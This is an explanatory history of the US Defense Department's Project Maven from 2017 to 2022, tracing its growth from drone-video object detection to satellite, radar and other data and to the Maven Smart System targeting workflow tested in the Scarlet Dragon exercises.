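# Project Maven's growth from drone video to data fusion, 2019–2022

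## 2017 to 2018: why Project Maven began with drone video

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program that applies machine learning to military intelligence. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017. Its first product was computer vision software that picked out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Between 2019 and 2022 the program took in satellite images, radar and non-image data, which its staff and contractors combined in a map-based software platform called the Maven Smart System. "Maven" refers to the whole program, not just the Smart System.

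Work started the program with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which he signed on April 26. He assigned the new team, the AWCFT, to the under secretary of defense for intelligence, gave it a steering group from the military services, the Joint Staff and the department's lawyers, and told the team to report to him every month. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan became its director, and Marine Col. Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer, ran it day to day.

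Work wanted the team to turn the department's mass of data into usable intelligence quickly, but its first task was much narrower. It was to automate part of the analysis of full-motion video, which is continuous video, usually of a small area, from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team had to organize the labeling of data, obtain algorithms and computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. If that worked, it was to bring similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence. By October 2017 the team was already drafting proposals for the next set of problems, according to *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* (Pellerin, 2017). The later growth beyond video was therefore planned from the start, at least within intelligence.

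Work did not mention targeting in the memo, but *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Manson told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. Her evidence for this early aim is largely what the founders told her years later, when the targeting system already existed, and such recollections tend to be shaped by hindsight. In July 2017 Cukor said publicly that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Strictly speaking, his statement is compatible with the aim Manson reports, since software can help a person find a target without selecting it.

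### Video that nobody watched

The US military had bought drones much faster than it could find people to watch their video. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Richard Shultz and Gen. Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, cite an estimate that drones sent back 327,000 hours of video in 2011. By another estimate they cite, Central Command, which covers the Middle East, could collect about 700,000 hours in 2017. When the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, visited Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analyzing the video from tactical drones, he was told that no one was.

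Much of the analysis was tedious. People counted cars or individuals on a screen and typed the counts into a spreadsheet or a slide, as Allen (2017) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of one drone's output. Shanahan told a 2017 conference that adding 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible", according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

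In October 2016 the Pentagon's intelligence office formed a working group to look for an automated solution. Its members spent two months on the options, visited AI companies, and concluded that commercial computer vision, which developers of self-driving cars were already using, would work on drone video if someone trained it on military data. Work wanted a demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026), a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, and this satisfied Work.

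Video was also a cautious choice. AI experts in industry and universities had advised the department to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Shanahan gave the news site Defense One much the same reason, saying that everybody had warned the team against taking on too much at first, so it needed a manageable problem and some early wins. Drone video was certainly narrow and rich in data, but the stakes depended on how it was used. A wrong count in a spreadsheet hurts nobody, but Allen pointed out at the time that analysts can also use drone video to judge whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to attack.

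### From a labeled frame to a box on the screen

The first difficulty was obtaining the video. The military kept its recordings in unconnected repositories, so Maven's engineers bought multi-terabyte hard drives and mailed them to units in the field. The units copied their best footage and shipped the drives to Special Operations Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Staff there sorted the footage, moved it to another platform for labeling, and copied it onto portable drives for the laboratories that built the algorithms. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time. Accounts of the older footage conflict. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of it and found it unusable, while Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the team trained its algorithms on thousands of hours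 of archived video from the Middle East. The two accounts may refer to different archives.

Next, labelers took still frames from the video, marked each object of interest and gave it a class, such as "person" or "truck". Maven started with 38 classes. The team first used volunteers from the military services, but their labels were inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. It then hired commercial labeling firms, with mixed results. By December 2017 people had labeled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have 1 million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, at another resolution, or among other trucks.

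The developers then trained a neural network as the detection model. In training, a computer repeatedly runs labeled frames through the network, compares the output with the human labels, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. This takes a lot of computing on graphics processors. The Pentagon had spent years and billions of dollars moving to the cloud, but not with this kind of work in mind, so Maven had to build its own computing clusters.

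The trained model then processed new video, which in 2017 it did on the computers that received the drone's feed, not on the drone. It drew a box around each object it detected, named the class and tried to follow the object as it moved. A separate Navy and Marine Corps program, Minotaur, worked out the object's coordinates and put it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. An analyst checked the boxes and corrected errors, which the developers used to improve the next version. Cukor wanted one analyst to be able to do two or three times as much work.

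### The first deployments

Maven met its deadline, fielding software in December 2017 to analyze video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days because, Shanahan explained, the new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the training video. According to Government Executive, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days and about 80 percent after a little over a week.

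Other accounts report lower accuracy. Shultz and Clarke put early accuracy at around 50 percent, with many false detections and difficulty in telling men, women and children apart. Kraus, following Manson's book, writes that the detections were wrong more than half the time. None of these accounts explains what counted as correct. A single percentage doesn't distinguish between putting a box around a bush and failing to put one around a person, which are very different errors to a soldier. The 80 percent figure is probably the top of the range, because it describes software that its makers had just spent a week tuning to one place.

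Sources disagree about where the algorithms were first used. Government Executive reported an undisclosed location in the Middle East, but Manson says it was Baledogle, a base in Somalia. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because someone on the team knew a commander. The software performed badly at first. The model assessed each frame separately, so it would recognize an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the box around the object flicker on and off. It also marked everything in view. The operators found this distracting and disconnected the software.

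Maven then sent a person who understood drone-video analysis to work alongside them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. That changed some skeptics' minds, though one success doesn't show how often the software missed people. In 2018 Maven's algorithms reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, but many potential users remained reluctant.

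### What a box leaves out

Even if the software works perfectly and draws a box marked "vehicle" around a truck, the commander learns only that there is a truck and, with Minotaur's help, roughly where it is. The box does not show what the truck is doing, whether any other source suggests that it belongs to the enemy, whether friendly troops or civilians are nearby, or which unit could respond in time.

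The first users soon saw this and asked for software that would track an object after finding it, warn them of activity just outside the area on the screen, help them learn the daily routine at a location, and indicate whether the people near a suspect were enemies or noncombatants. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the military's difficulties into three: too few analysts for the video, sources that did not connect with one another, and no link between an identified target and the forces that could strike it. Object detection helps mainly with the first. Cukor later recalled that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analyzing it. Those are surely rough estimates, but if they are close, better object detection alone could not have saved much time.

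Other sensors could fill some of the gaps:

- Wide-area motion imagery consists of repeated images of a large area, such as a town, at a few frames a second or fewer. The team's plan in 2017 was to move on to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras of this kind on the large Reaper drone. Shanahan called the labeling and training for it a "PhD-level problem".
- Electro-optical imagery is pictures made from visible or near-visible light, from aircraft or satellites.
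- Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving sensor gathers. It works at night and through cloud.

Adding sensors creates a new problem of how to combine their output. Officials and companies usually call the solution "data fusion", but they use the phrase for two different things. Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors to judge one object. For example, if a camera and a radar each give weak signs of a truck, the software calculates how likely a truck is given both. Data integration puts many sources into a common format and display, whether or not anything combines their evidence. The radar return and the camera's detection appear on the same map, and a person decides whether they show the same truck.

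The second is easier and often very useful. In Iraq in the 2000s, a US special operations task force built large databases in which analysts could search many kinds of intelligence at once, including captured documents and phones. Shultz and Clarke call this "multi-INT data fusion", but the work they describe is mostly integration. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bateman draws a related distinction between two functions of the later Smart System, gathering many sources into one picture and using AI to recognize what is in them. A platform can do both without any sensor fusion in the strict sense.

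### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Cukor had hoped that Google would build both the detection algorithms and the combined picture, a kind of Google Earth for war. Google signed its contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), and worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). After employees protested against military work, Google told staff on June 1, 2018 that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Cukor then called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and over six months it built a pilot of the interface in competition with other firms. The Next Web (2019), repeating a Business Insider story, presented Palantir as Google's replacement in analyzing drone video. In Manson's later and more detailed account, Palantir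 built the interface while a startup, Xnor.ai, maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought the startup in early 2020. Palantir most likely started in the second half of 2018. Kraus writes that Cukor worked with Palantir and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory on a display platform that year, and Palantir's *U.S. Army Research Lab Expands Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Contract* also gives 2018 for its first work with the Army Research Laboratory, which managed Maven's main contracts. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), ECS Federal remained the integrator that brought in companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services and dropped others. Palantir at one point worked under ECS and later became a co-prime contractor alongside it, with the main responsibility for the interface and workflow software.

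## 2019 to 2022: satellite images, radar and data that are not images

By February 2019, a month before Google's contract ran out, the Pentagon was describing Maven to Congress as a program for much more than drone video. The description is in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), one of the short texts that explain each line of the research budget. A US fiscal year starts the October before, so this text covers fiscal 2020, when Maven moved to a budget line of its own. It lists video from tactical, medium-altitude and high-altitude aircraft, wide-area motion imagery, and four other kinds of data:

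- Captured enemy material, such as documents, phones and computer drives.
- Acoustic intelligence, meaning recorded sounds. The Navy uses it to find ships and submarines.
- Overhead persistent infrared, from satellites that watch for heat such as the flame of a missile launch.
- Publicly available information, such as social media posts.

This is a long list for a program that had fielded its first video software only 14 months earlier. The 2017 Department of Defense memo that founded Maven probably explains part of the list's length. In it, Work also told the team to consolidate existing AI projects across defense intelligence, so some of these efforts may have started elsewhere.

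A year later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020), which covers fiscal 2021, repeated the list almost word for word. It added that Maven's video software was now running at 40 sites across the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, and that the team was adapting it to find tanks, artillery, airplanes and missile launchers. (Forty is fewer than the 60-plus sites reported for 2018, perhaps because it counts only one version of the software.) The new objects mattered because the software had been trained on footage from counterinsurgency campaigns, where the enemy drove pickup trucks. A war against another state's army needs different labels and different training footage. The same problem came up in Ukraine. Albon's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* reports that NGA began training models to recognize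 destroyed equipment, which it had not usually done before.

Neither text gives a site count for any data other than video, so an entry on the list could mean a working model or a small trial. The repeated wording suggests that officials copied it from the earlier text into the later one.

The public descriptions of the fiscal 2023 request were mostly about who would run the program. Defense One (2022) reported that the new CDAO would oversee "an expansion of Project Maven", while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022) reported that NGA would take over the geospatial work. Mark Munsell, a senior technology official at NGA, said that most of Maven's lines of effort involved geospatial intelligence, according to C4ISRNET's *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon’s signature AI scheme* (2022). He had a reason to stress that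 part, since his agency was about to receive it. Still, his statement is a useful corrective to the budget list, because Maven was still mainly about pictures of the ground even after it had taken on sounds, documents and social media.

### The planned cut that did not happen

The money changed much more than the wording did. These are the research budget figures in the two texts, in millions of dollars:

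| Fiscal year | Plan of February 2019 | Plan of February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 221.2 | – |
| 2021 | 45.3 | 250.1 |
| 2022 | 45.2 | 252.2 |
| 2023 | 45.2 | 120.2 |
| 2024 | 46.3 | 121.3 |

In 2019 the Pentagon planned to spend heavily on Project Maven for one year and then cut its budget by about 80 percent. It then requested $250 million for the year when the cut was due. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave a one-sentence explanation for the increase, citing the department's "realization of the importance of AI" for the National Defense Strategy, the 2018 document that made competition with China and Russia the priority. The office did not say what the extra money would buy.

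Officials wrote in 2019 that they had raised the 2020 figure to invest in "critical AI architecture", which would let AI spread to work other than geospatial intelligence. I think planners first treated this as a one-time cost and then found, or decided, that it was a continuing one. Models need retraining whenever the sensors, terrain or targets change, so spending continues after the computers are in place.

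The apparent rise in Maven's budget from $221 million in 2020 to $250 million in the 2021 request is probably just bookkeeping. The 2020 plan had another $20.8 million for operations and maintenance and $8.2 million for procurement in separate accounts, which brings its total to $250.3 million. For 2021 the Pentagon moved Maven to a pilot scheme that funds developing, buying and running software from a single account.

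The House wanted to cut $50 million from the request, but negotiators for the two chambers authorized the full amount, the trade publication Defense Daily reported. An authorization permits spending, and a separate appropriation provides the money. The House Armed Services Committee had also sought an extra $10 million for Gorgon Stare, a wide-area motion imagery system, partly to improve its machine learning for Maven, and complained that the Air Force had requested nothing to modernize it. The final bill moved that money to the U-2 spy plane.

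The February 2020 plan still showed a steep drop in funding, but moved it to 2023. Defense Daily presumed that the military services would be fielding the AI themselves by then. That is plausible, but the previous plan had been wrong by a factor of more than five within a year, so the figures for later years are weak evidence of what the Pentagon went on to spend.

### Why a video model could not simply be reused

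Neither budget text mentions synthetic-aperture radar or ordinary satellite photographs. The best public evidence for both is in the subcontracts of ECS Federal, Maven's integrator. *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021), a report for the research group Tech Inquiry, uses federal spending records to trace three of ECS's Maven contracts, codenamed KUBERA, PAVEMENT and AVALANCHE. A later set of slides, *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022), quotes the descriptions of the work. These descriptions show what ECS paid other companies to attempt, which may differ from what soldiers used. ECS claims in a sales brochure to have fielded "hundreds of operational algorithms" for Maven, including some for radar, but gives no breakdown.

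Each new kind of data required new training at the least, since the existing networks had learned only from drone video.

**Satellite photographs.** PAVEMENT included Maxar's DeepCore, a computer vision package for satellite images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists a "Broad Area Search-Targeting" effort in overhead images among the agency's existing work, alongside full-motion video. NGA probably inherited the effort from Maven. The main difficulty is scale. If each pixel covers 50 centimeters, a tank 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide takes up 14 pixels by 7. A scene 10 kilometers on each side has 400 million pixels, and shrinking it to the size that a typical network accepts would erase the tank. Developers instead cut the scene into tiles and run the network on each one. Tiles 512 pixels wide produce about 1,600 per scene, so a network that wrongly finds a tank in 1 percent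 of tiles will report about 16 false tanks. Because the scene is a still image, the software cannot check a doubtful object against the next frame.

KUBERA and PAVEMENT also covered multispectral images, which record several bands of light, often including some that people cannot see. These images can help reveal camouflage, because green paint and living leaves may reflect near-infrared light differently. But a network built for three colors has no input for the extra bands, so developers have to change its first layer and retrain it.

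KUBERA included algorithms for still images from synthetic-aperture radar. These images look somewhat like photographs, but their brightness shows how strongly a surface reflects the radar pulse back to the sensor. Calm water and smooth roads reflect the pulse away and look black, while metal corners look bright. A tank may appear as a cluster of bright points that changes when the aircraft views it from another angle, and tall objects seem to lean toward the sensor. The images are also grainy, because each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, which reinforce or cancel one another more or less at random. A network that has learned edges and textures from video can mistake this grain, called speckle, for detail.

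People have trouble with these images too. Under AVALANCHE, the software company Rebellion Defense was to colorize images from the Reaper drone's Lynx radar so that labelers could label them more accurately. A model trained on bad labels learns their mistakes, and the earlier labels had presumably not been good enough.

The best-documented effort outside imagery is Project Harbinger, an acoustic project that the AWCFT started. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) puts its cost at $5.2 million in 2019 and reports that the Navy had already tested it on an attack submarine. To analyze sound, developers often turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. They can then use the same type of network as for photographs, though they have to train it on labeled sounds. The Navy planned to take Harbinger over in 2020 for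 $8 million, of which $3.6 million was for algorithms and computing, $1.5 million for labeling and only $0.3 million for fielding it to the fleet. Maven seems to have kept some acoustic work, since PAVEMENT included models "to detect and classify acoustic signatures".

**Captured material.** KUBERA's description refers to an "established" pipeline for captured enemy material. The military had already seen the need for one in Iraq. In the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, Shultz and Clarke describe how the special operations task force there went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, and how the documents, drives and phones it brought back became unmanageable. Software that draws boxes around objects in images is of little use for this material. A program has to read the text in a photographed page, identify the language, translate it, pick out names and places, and match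 them with other records. Errors at each step carry into the next. If the software reads each digit correctly 98 percent of the time, it will get all ten digits of a phone number right only about 82 percent of the time, and a single wrong digit can link the owner to a stranger. Names are harder still, because one Arabic name can have many spellings in English.

The work under KUBERA included collecting publicly available information, describing people's networks, behavior and relationships, and estimating where users were. The company Clarifai supplied facial recognition, though Poulson's slides do not show which data it was for. ECS also held two related contracts for a store of public information on an unclassified Army network called SUNet. Its subcontractors on those contracts included Palantir and Venntel, a broker of location-tracking data. "Publicly available" therefore seems to cover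 data that anyone can buy as well as what people post publicly. A model for this material has to handle posts that are false, old or copied from elsewhere, and most of the people in the data will have no connection to any enemy.

For each new sensor, Maven could reuse its computing clusters and its experience of running labeling projects. Developers also often start with a network that has already learned general visual features from ordinary photographs. But each sensor needed its own labeled examples and tests, and good results on video might not carry over.

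### Two detectors and one tank

AVALANCHE also included a prototype "smart sensor" that would apply AI to "multi-sensor fused data at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft. This is the subcontracts' clearest sign of sensor fusion in the strict sense. Another AVALANCHE item, "fused data output" from public and commercial sources, sounds more like data integration. Running the software on the aircraft was an aim listed in the 2019 budget text, and C4ISRNET reported that by April 2022 the Army had tested Maven software on a Gray Eagle drone in the Arizona desert.

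An example shows why a second sensor is worth so much effort. The numbers are illustrative because the budget texts and subcontract descriptions don't give error rates. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 sites have a tank. An optical detector flags 80 percent of the sites with a tank and mistakenly flags 5 percent of those without one. A radar detector flags 70 percent of the sites with a tank and 10 percent of those without one.

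| | Sites with a tank | Sites without | Chance of a tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any detection | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Optical detector flags the site | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Radar agrees, errors independent | 56 | about 50 | 53% |
| Radar agrees, 200 decoys fool both | 56 | about 224 | 20% |

Because sites without tanks are so common, 86 percent of the optical detector's alarms are false. If the radar also reports a tank, the chance that one is there rises from 14 to 53 percent. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and each alarm multiplies them by the detector's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 16 for the optical detector and 7 for the radar. The resulting odds are 112 to 99, or about 53 percent.

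This multiplication is valid only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 200 of the empty sites hold inflatable tanks with metal reflectors inside, which set off both detectors every time. If other false alarms are slightly rarer, the overall error rates can stay the same, so testing either detector alone would not reveal the problem. But when both flag a site, the chance of a real tank is only 20 percent. In the extreme case, where everything that causes a false alarm from the camera also causes one from the radar, agreement lowers the chance of a real tank from 14 to about 10 percent, because the radar still misses some of the real tanks.

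An enemy has good reason to build such decoys, so anyone fusing sensors needs to test them on the same objects to learn how often they fail together. Requiring both sensors to agree would also miss 44 of the 100 tanks, even if their errors were independent. And the software must first establish that the optical box and the radar echo belong to the same object, which is hard if their coordinates differ by more than the distance between two parked vehicles. A common map, of the kind Maven was starting to build, lets a person see the two detections together but does not do these calculations.

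### The Inspector General's evaluation

In *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined whether officials had monitored the project's contracts according to federal and Pentagon rules. The evaluators worked from October 2020 to October 2021 and published the report on January 6, 2022. They did not test the algorithms, and because of COVID-19 they worked entirely by teleconference, interview and document review.

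The evaluation covered four contracts and one cooperative agreement from September 2018 to February 2020. It did not cover AVALANCHE, which came later. ECS Federal held three of the contracts, PAVEMENT, KUBERA and BRONZE. The MORSE Corporation held the fourth, and Carnegie Mellon University led a group of academic institutions under the cooperative agreement. An Army contracting office in Maryland awarded them, and an official at the Army Research Laboratory managed them day to day. The chief of the AWCFT served as technical monitor, checking whether the work met the requirements.

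The team still used the 90-day sprints that Work had ordered in 2017. The report also describes a six-month cycle for producing each improved algorithm, so a new version may have taken two sprints, but redactions around the passage make this hard to confirm. The officials met the contractor and reviewed its finances every week, and the AWCFT inspected the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding.

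The DoD Inspector General found that they had monitored the contracts successfully and followed the rules. It criticized the AWCFT for never writing down its methods. The AWCFT had invented measures and procedures as it went along because existing ones did not suit AI, and this knowledge could be lost when people left or the program moved to a new owner. C4ISRNET opened its story with this failure, which makes the report sound harsher than it is. After discussing the issue with the evaluators in October 2021, the AWCFT produced a standard operating procedure, a description of roles and an acquisition guide, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider using Maven's methods more widely, remained open.

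I would read the favorable finding narrowly. The technical monitor also headed the program, so the person judging the deliverables had a strong interest in their success. That may have been unavoidable, since few others in the department understood the work. But a well-managed contract can still produce a poor algorithm, and readers cannot tell from the report whether these algorithms were any good. In the public version, officials blacked out much of the background on Maven's mission and parts of the account of how the team measured and inspected the work. That version lists the contracts by codename without giving their purposes. Poulson's research supplies some of the missing information for KUBERA and PAVEMENT, but he did not trace BRONZE. An earlier Inspector General evaluation of Maven, from November 2019, is classified in full.

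Three years after his first report, Poulson wrote in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the government had deleted some of the public records behind his research. The deleted entries covered about $200 million in contracts, including PAVEMENT, worth $142 million, and one of the SUNet awards. A defense official justified the deletions by citing two provisions of the federal contracting rules. One lets agencies withhold entries that are classified or would compromise national security, and the other covers agencies that are exempt from the rules altogether. The Pentagon would not say which agency the exemption referred to. Tech Inquiry has kept copies of the deleted entries.

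## 2020 to 2022: how detections became the Maven Smart System

Maven's detection models could draw a labeled box around an object on an analyst's screen. Before anyone could fire at that object, soldiers had to pass its location to other systems, check for friendly troops and civilians, choose a weapon and get permission, largely by hand. Between 2020 and 2022, Maven's software took on more of these steps. Its most important users shifted from intelligence analysts to the officers who plan "fires", the military's term for artillery, missiles and air-delivered weapons.

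The fullest account of this change is a 2024 case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco and her colleagues interviewed members of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors from June 2023 to February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They quoted interviewees anonymously. CSET did the study with the corps and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had worked on an early version of the display, to draw lessons from a success. The study is good evidence of how the participants understood their work, but weaker evidence of how well the software performed.

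### From intelligence to artillery

Cukor had written about joining intelligence to operations before he came to the Pentagon. In Iraq and Afghanistan the United States had enormous firepower but could not always put it in the right place. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was "to go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations".

The Army first made a military intelligence brigade the Maven team's main point of contact. Cukor found more willing partners in the XVIII Airborne Corps, which is based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, commands four divisions and deploys at short notice. C4ISRNET later reported that the corps' commander, Lt. Gen. Michael Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who coordinated the corps' fires, led the work.

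Kurilla judged progress more by how efficiently the corps handled targets than by whether developers had delivered a planned list of features. This let O'Callaghan set goals instead of fixed requirements and revise them in each 90-day cycle, which ended in an exercise. The program sometimes gave the same task to competing companies. At various times it had two interface developers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of computer vision.

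The new direction upset people who had other plans for Maven. The intelligence community had expected the team to spend its money on analysis, Probasco writes, but some of it now went to the corps' artillery. Analysts and fires officers also wanted different things from the software. An analyst may want to watch a truck for a week to learn who uses it, while a fires officer needs its exact location immediately. Manson told Bateman that Cukor's push for one platform was controversial within Maven too, and the military already had plenty of digital maps.

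### One map and one chain of approvals

Most public descriptions of the software cover versions from 2023 or later, so some of the features below may have been added after 2022. The basic design has four parts.

The first is a common data model, which Palantir calls an "ontology". Sensors produce data in incompatible formats, and the software converts the data into the same kinds of record. The model defines what the system can describe, such as vehicles, units and launchers, their properties and how they are related. A box from a drone video and a bright patch in a radar image can both become a "detection" with a location, a time and a source. A user can then search for both at once without knowing how either sensor works. Cukor had seen how useful this could be in Afghanistan in 2011, where Palantir's earlier software combined scattered records and showed that US forces had raided a single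 location at least 20 times, according to Kraus.

This is data integration, so a person still has to match detections from different sensors. In October 2021, O'Callaghan said the corps was only "starting to look at correlational AI to bring multiple factors together", according to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021). So any sensor fusion in the strict sense was probably at an early stage.

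Next, the software puts the detections on a map alongside friendly forces, civilians and sites that the military must not strike, which adds much of the context missing from a box on a drone video. The third part is access control, which shows different data and a different interface to people with different jobs or security clearances. For example, an allied officer could see where a target is without seeing the classified image that revealed it.

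Finally, the software passes approvals along digitally. An analyst checks a detection and sends it to an officer who chooses targets, and the officer sends it to a firing unit. After the strike, the detection goes back to analysts, who assess the damage. A Pentagon official said in a 2026 talk quoted by CSIS that staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

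These approvals keep people involved, though less than before. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that the system's developers had counted six points in the decision process where a person took part. Software replaced the person at three and left a person supervising at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike. But an officer in her book, quoted by Kraus, described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could mean that the detections were obviously right or that the officer had stopped checking them properly, and a log of approvals would look the same either way.

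### The first strike and its two clocks

The corps tested the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander in 2024, called the early rounds "a pickup game". The Army had not formally sanctioned them, so the corps relied on whichever units wanted to join.

In an early trial, the corps obtained satellite images of its training grounds. A Maven algorithm scanned them and suggested a tank as a target. Soldiers in the command post looked at the images and confirmed that the algorithm was right. The system then sent the target data to a rocket launcher, which fired and destroyed the tank.

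Accounts of the exercise differ on its date and target. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces part of Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg feature, describes a summer evening in 2020, with a decommissioned tank as the target and a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, as the weapon. In Cogbill's account, which C4ISRNET reported, the exercise took place in late 2020 and a Marine missile system hit an inflatable tank. The launcher could be the same in both accounts, since the Marines also use HIMARS.

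Sources differ on when Scarlet Dragon began, but it probably started with a tabletop exercise around September 2020, followed by a live firing in December. The Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes the 2020 start as a tabletop exercise, which involves no troops or live weapons, in the basement of the corps' headquarters. Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In ‘Scarlet Dragon’* dates the launch to September 2020. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) dates the first test-fire to December 2020, and Cogbill gave the same month for the first exercise, according to MeriTalk (2024).

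Manson's summer scene could be an earlier firing that the corps did not count as part of the series, or the December strike misdated. December is the better supported date for the first firing, because C4ISRNET reported that date ten months afterward, while Manson's feature appeared more than three years later.

O'Callaghan's team also ran a preliminary experiment, apparently in August 2020, to see how many targets it could find in an hour, but realized that the number of decisions it could make was a more useful measure. The software produced so many targets at once that older computer systems, which handled them one after another, crashed. O'Callaghan gave Defense One no figures. Army leaders later set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to reject a target.

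Cogbill used the term "digital target pass" for taking in data, using AI to identify potential targets and passing them digitally to a shooter. He said the first one took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, and that by August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute. The published accounts of his talk do not specify exactly where in the process either measurement started and ended.

The first figure probably covers the whole process from the image to the launcher, with people doing much of the work in between. The second may cover only the handoff of a target that someone has already approved, because downloading a satellite image, running the model and having a person check the result carefully would be difficult to fit into 60 seconds. If so, the corps became much faster at handing off targets, but the figures do not show that it could find and strike a target more than 700 times as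 fast.

Most of the gain seems to have come after October 2021. That month, Col. Melissa Solsbury, the corps' chief data officer, said the time to move data from sensor to shooter had fallen by nearly half since the first event. If she meant the same process as Cogbill, it still took more than six hours.

### October 2021: four states and no bombs

In the March 2021 round, participants practiced operations across land, sea and air. The June round had twice as many units and platforms, and it showed that planners had not trained enough with synthetic-aperture radar images or prepared for limited communications bandwidth.

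They worked on both in Scarlet Dragon IV, during the week of October 4, 2021. The corps searched about 7,200 square kilometers of ranges from Virginia to Georgia, with thousands of potential targets. NGA supplied satellite images, and nearly 20 units and platforms from several services took part. F-35s were to drop two guided bombs on a target that the software had helped find, using a ten-digit grid coordinate, which gives a position to the nearest meter.

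C4ISRNET reported that the bombs stayed on the aircraft because the weather made the drop unsafe. The weather gave the corps a chance to try the radar images, but the exercise tested only the steps before the strike. Officials did not say how many of the software's detections were wrong. Even a good model can produce many false alarms over such an area. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one false tank in every hundred image tiles, it would produce about 1,150 over 7,200 square kilometers. Someone has to reject each one, which helps explain why O'Callaghan cared about decisions per hour.

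The exercise also included a new way to get satellite images. Two companies, Maxar and BlackSky, sent them straight from their satellites to Army terminals, Solsbury told Breaking Defense. The Army had long complained that intelligence agencies were slow to pass on satellite data. *US Army's ‘Scarlet Dragon' project aims to use AI, satellites for targeting* (Wasserbly, 2021) reports that officials, citing security, would not tell reporters how the data reached the ground. An official from the agency that buys the images had described the downlinks at a public conference days earlier.

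Each service brought its own software and hardware. Probasco cites the integration of these systems as evidence that the platform could accept sources its designers had not planned for. That flexibility mattered because commanders rarely get to choose which sensors or allies they will have in a war.

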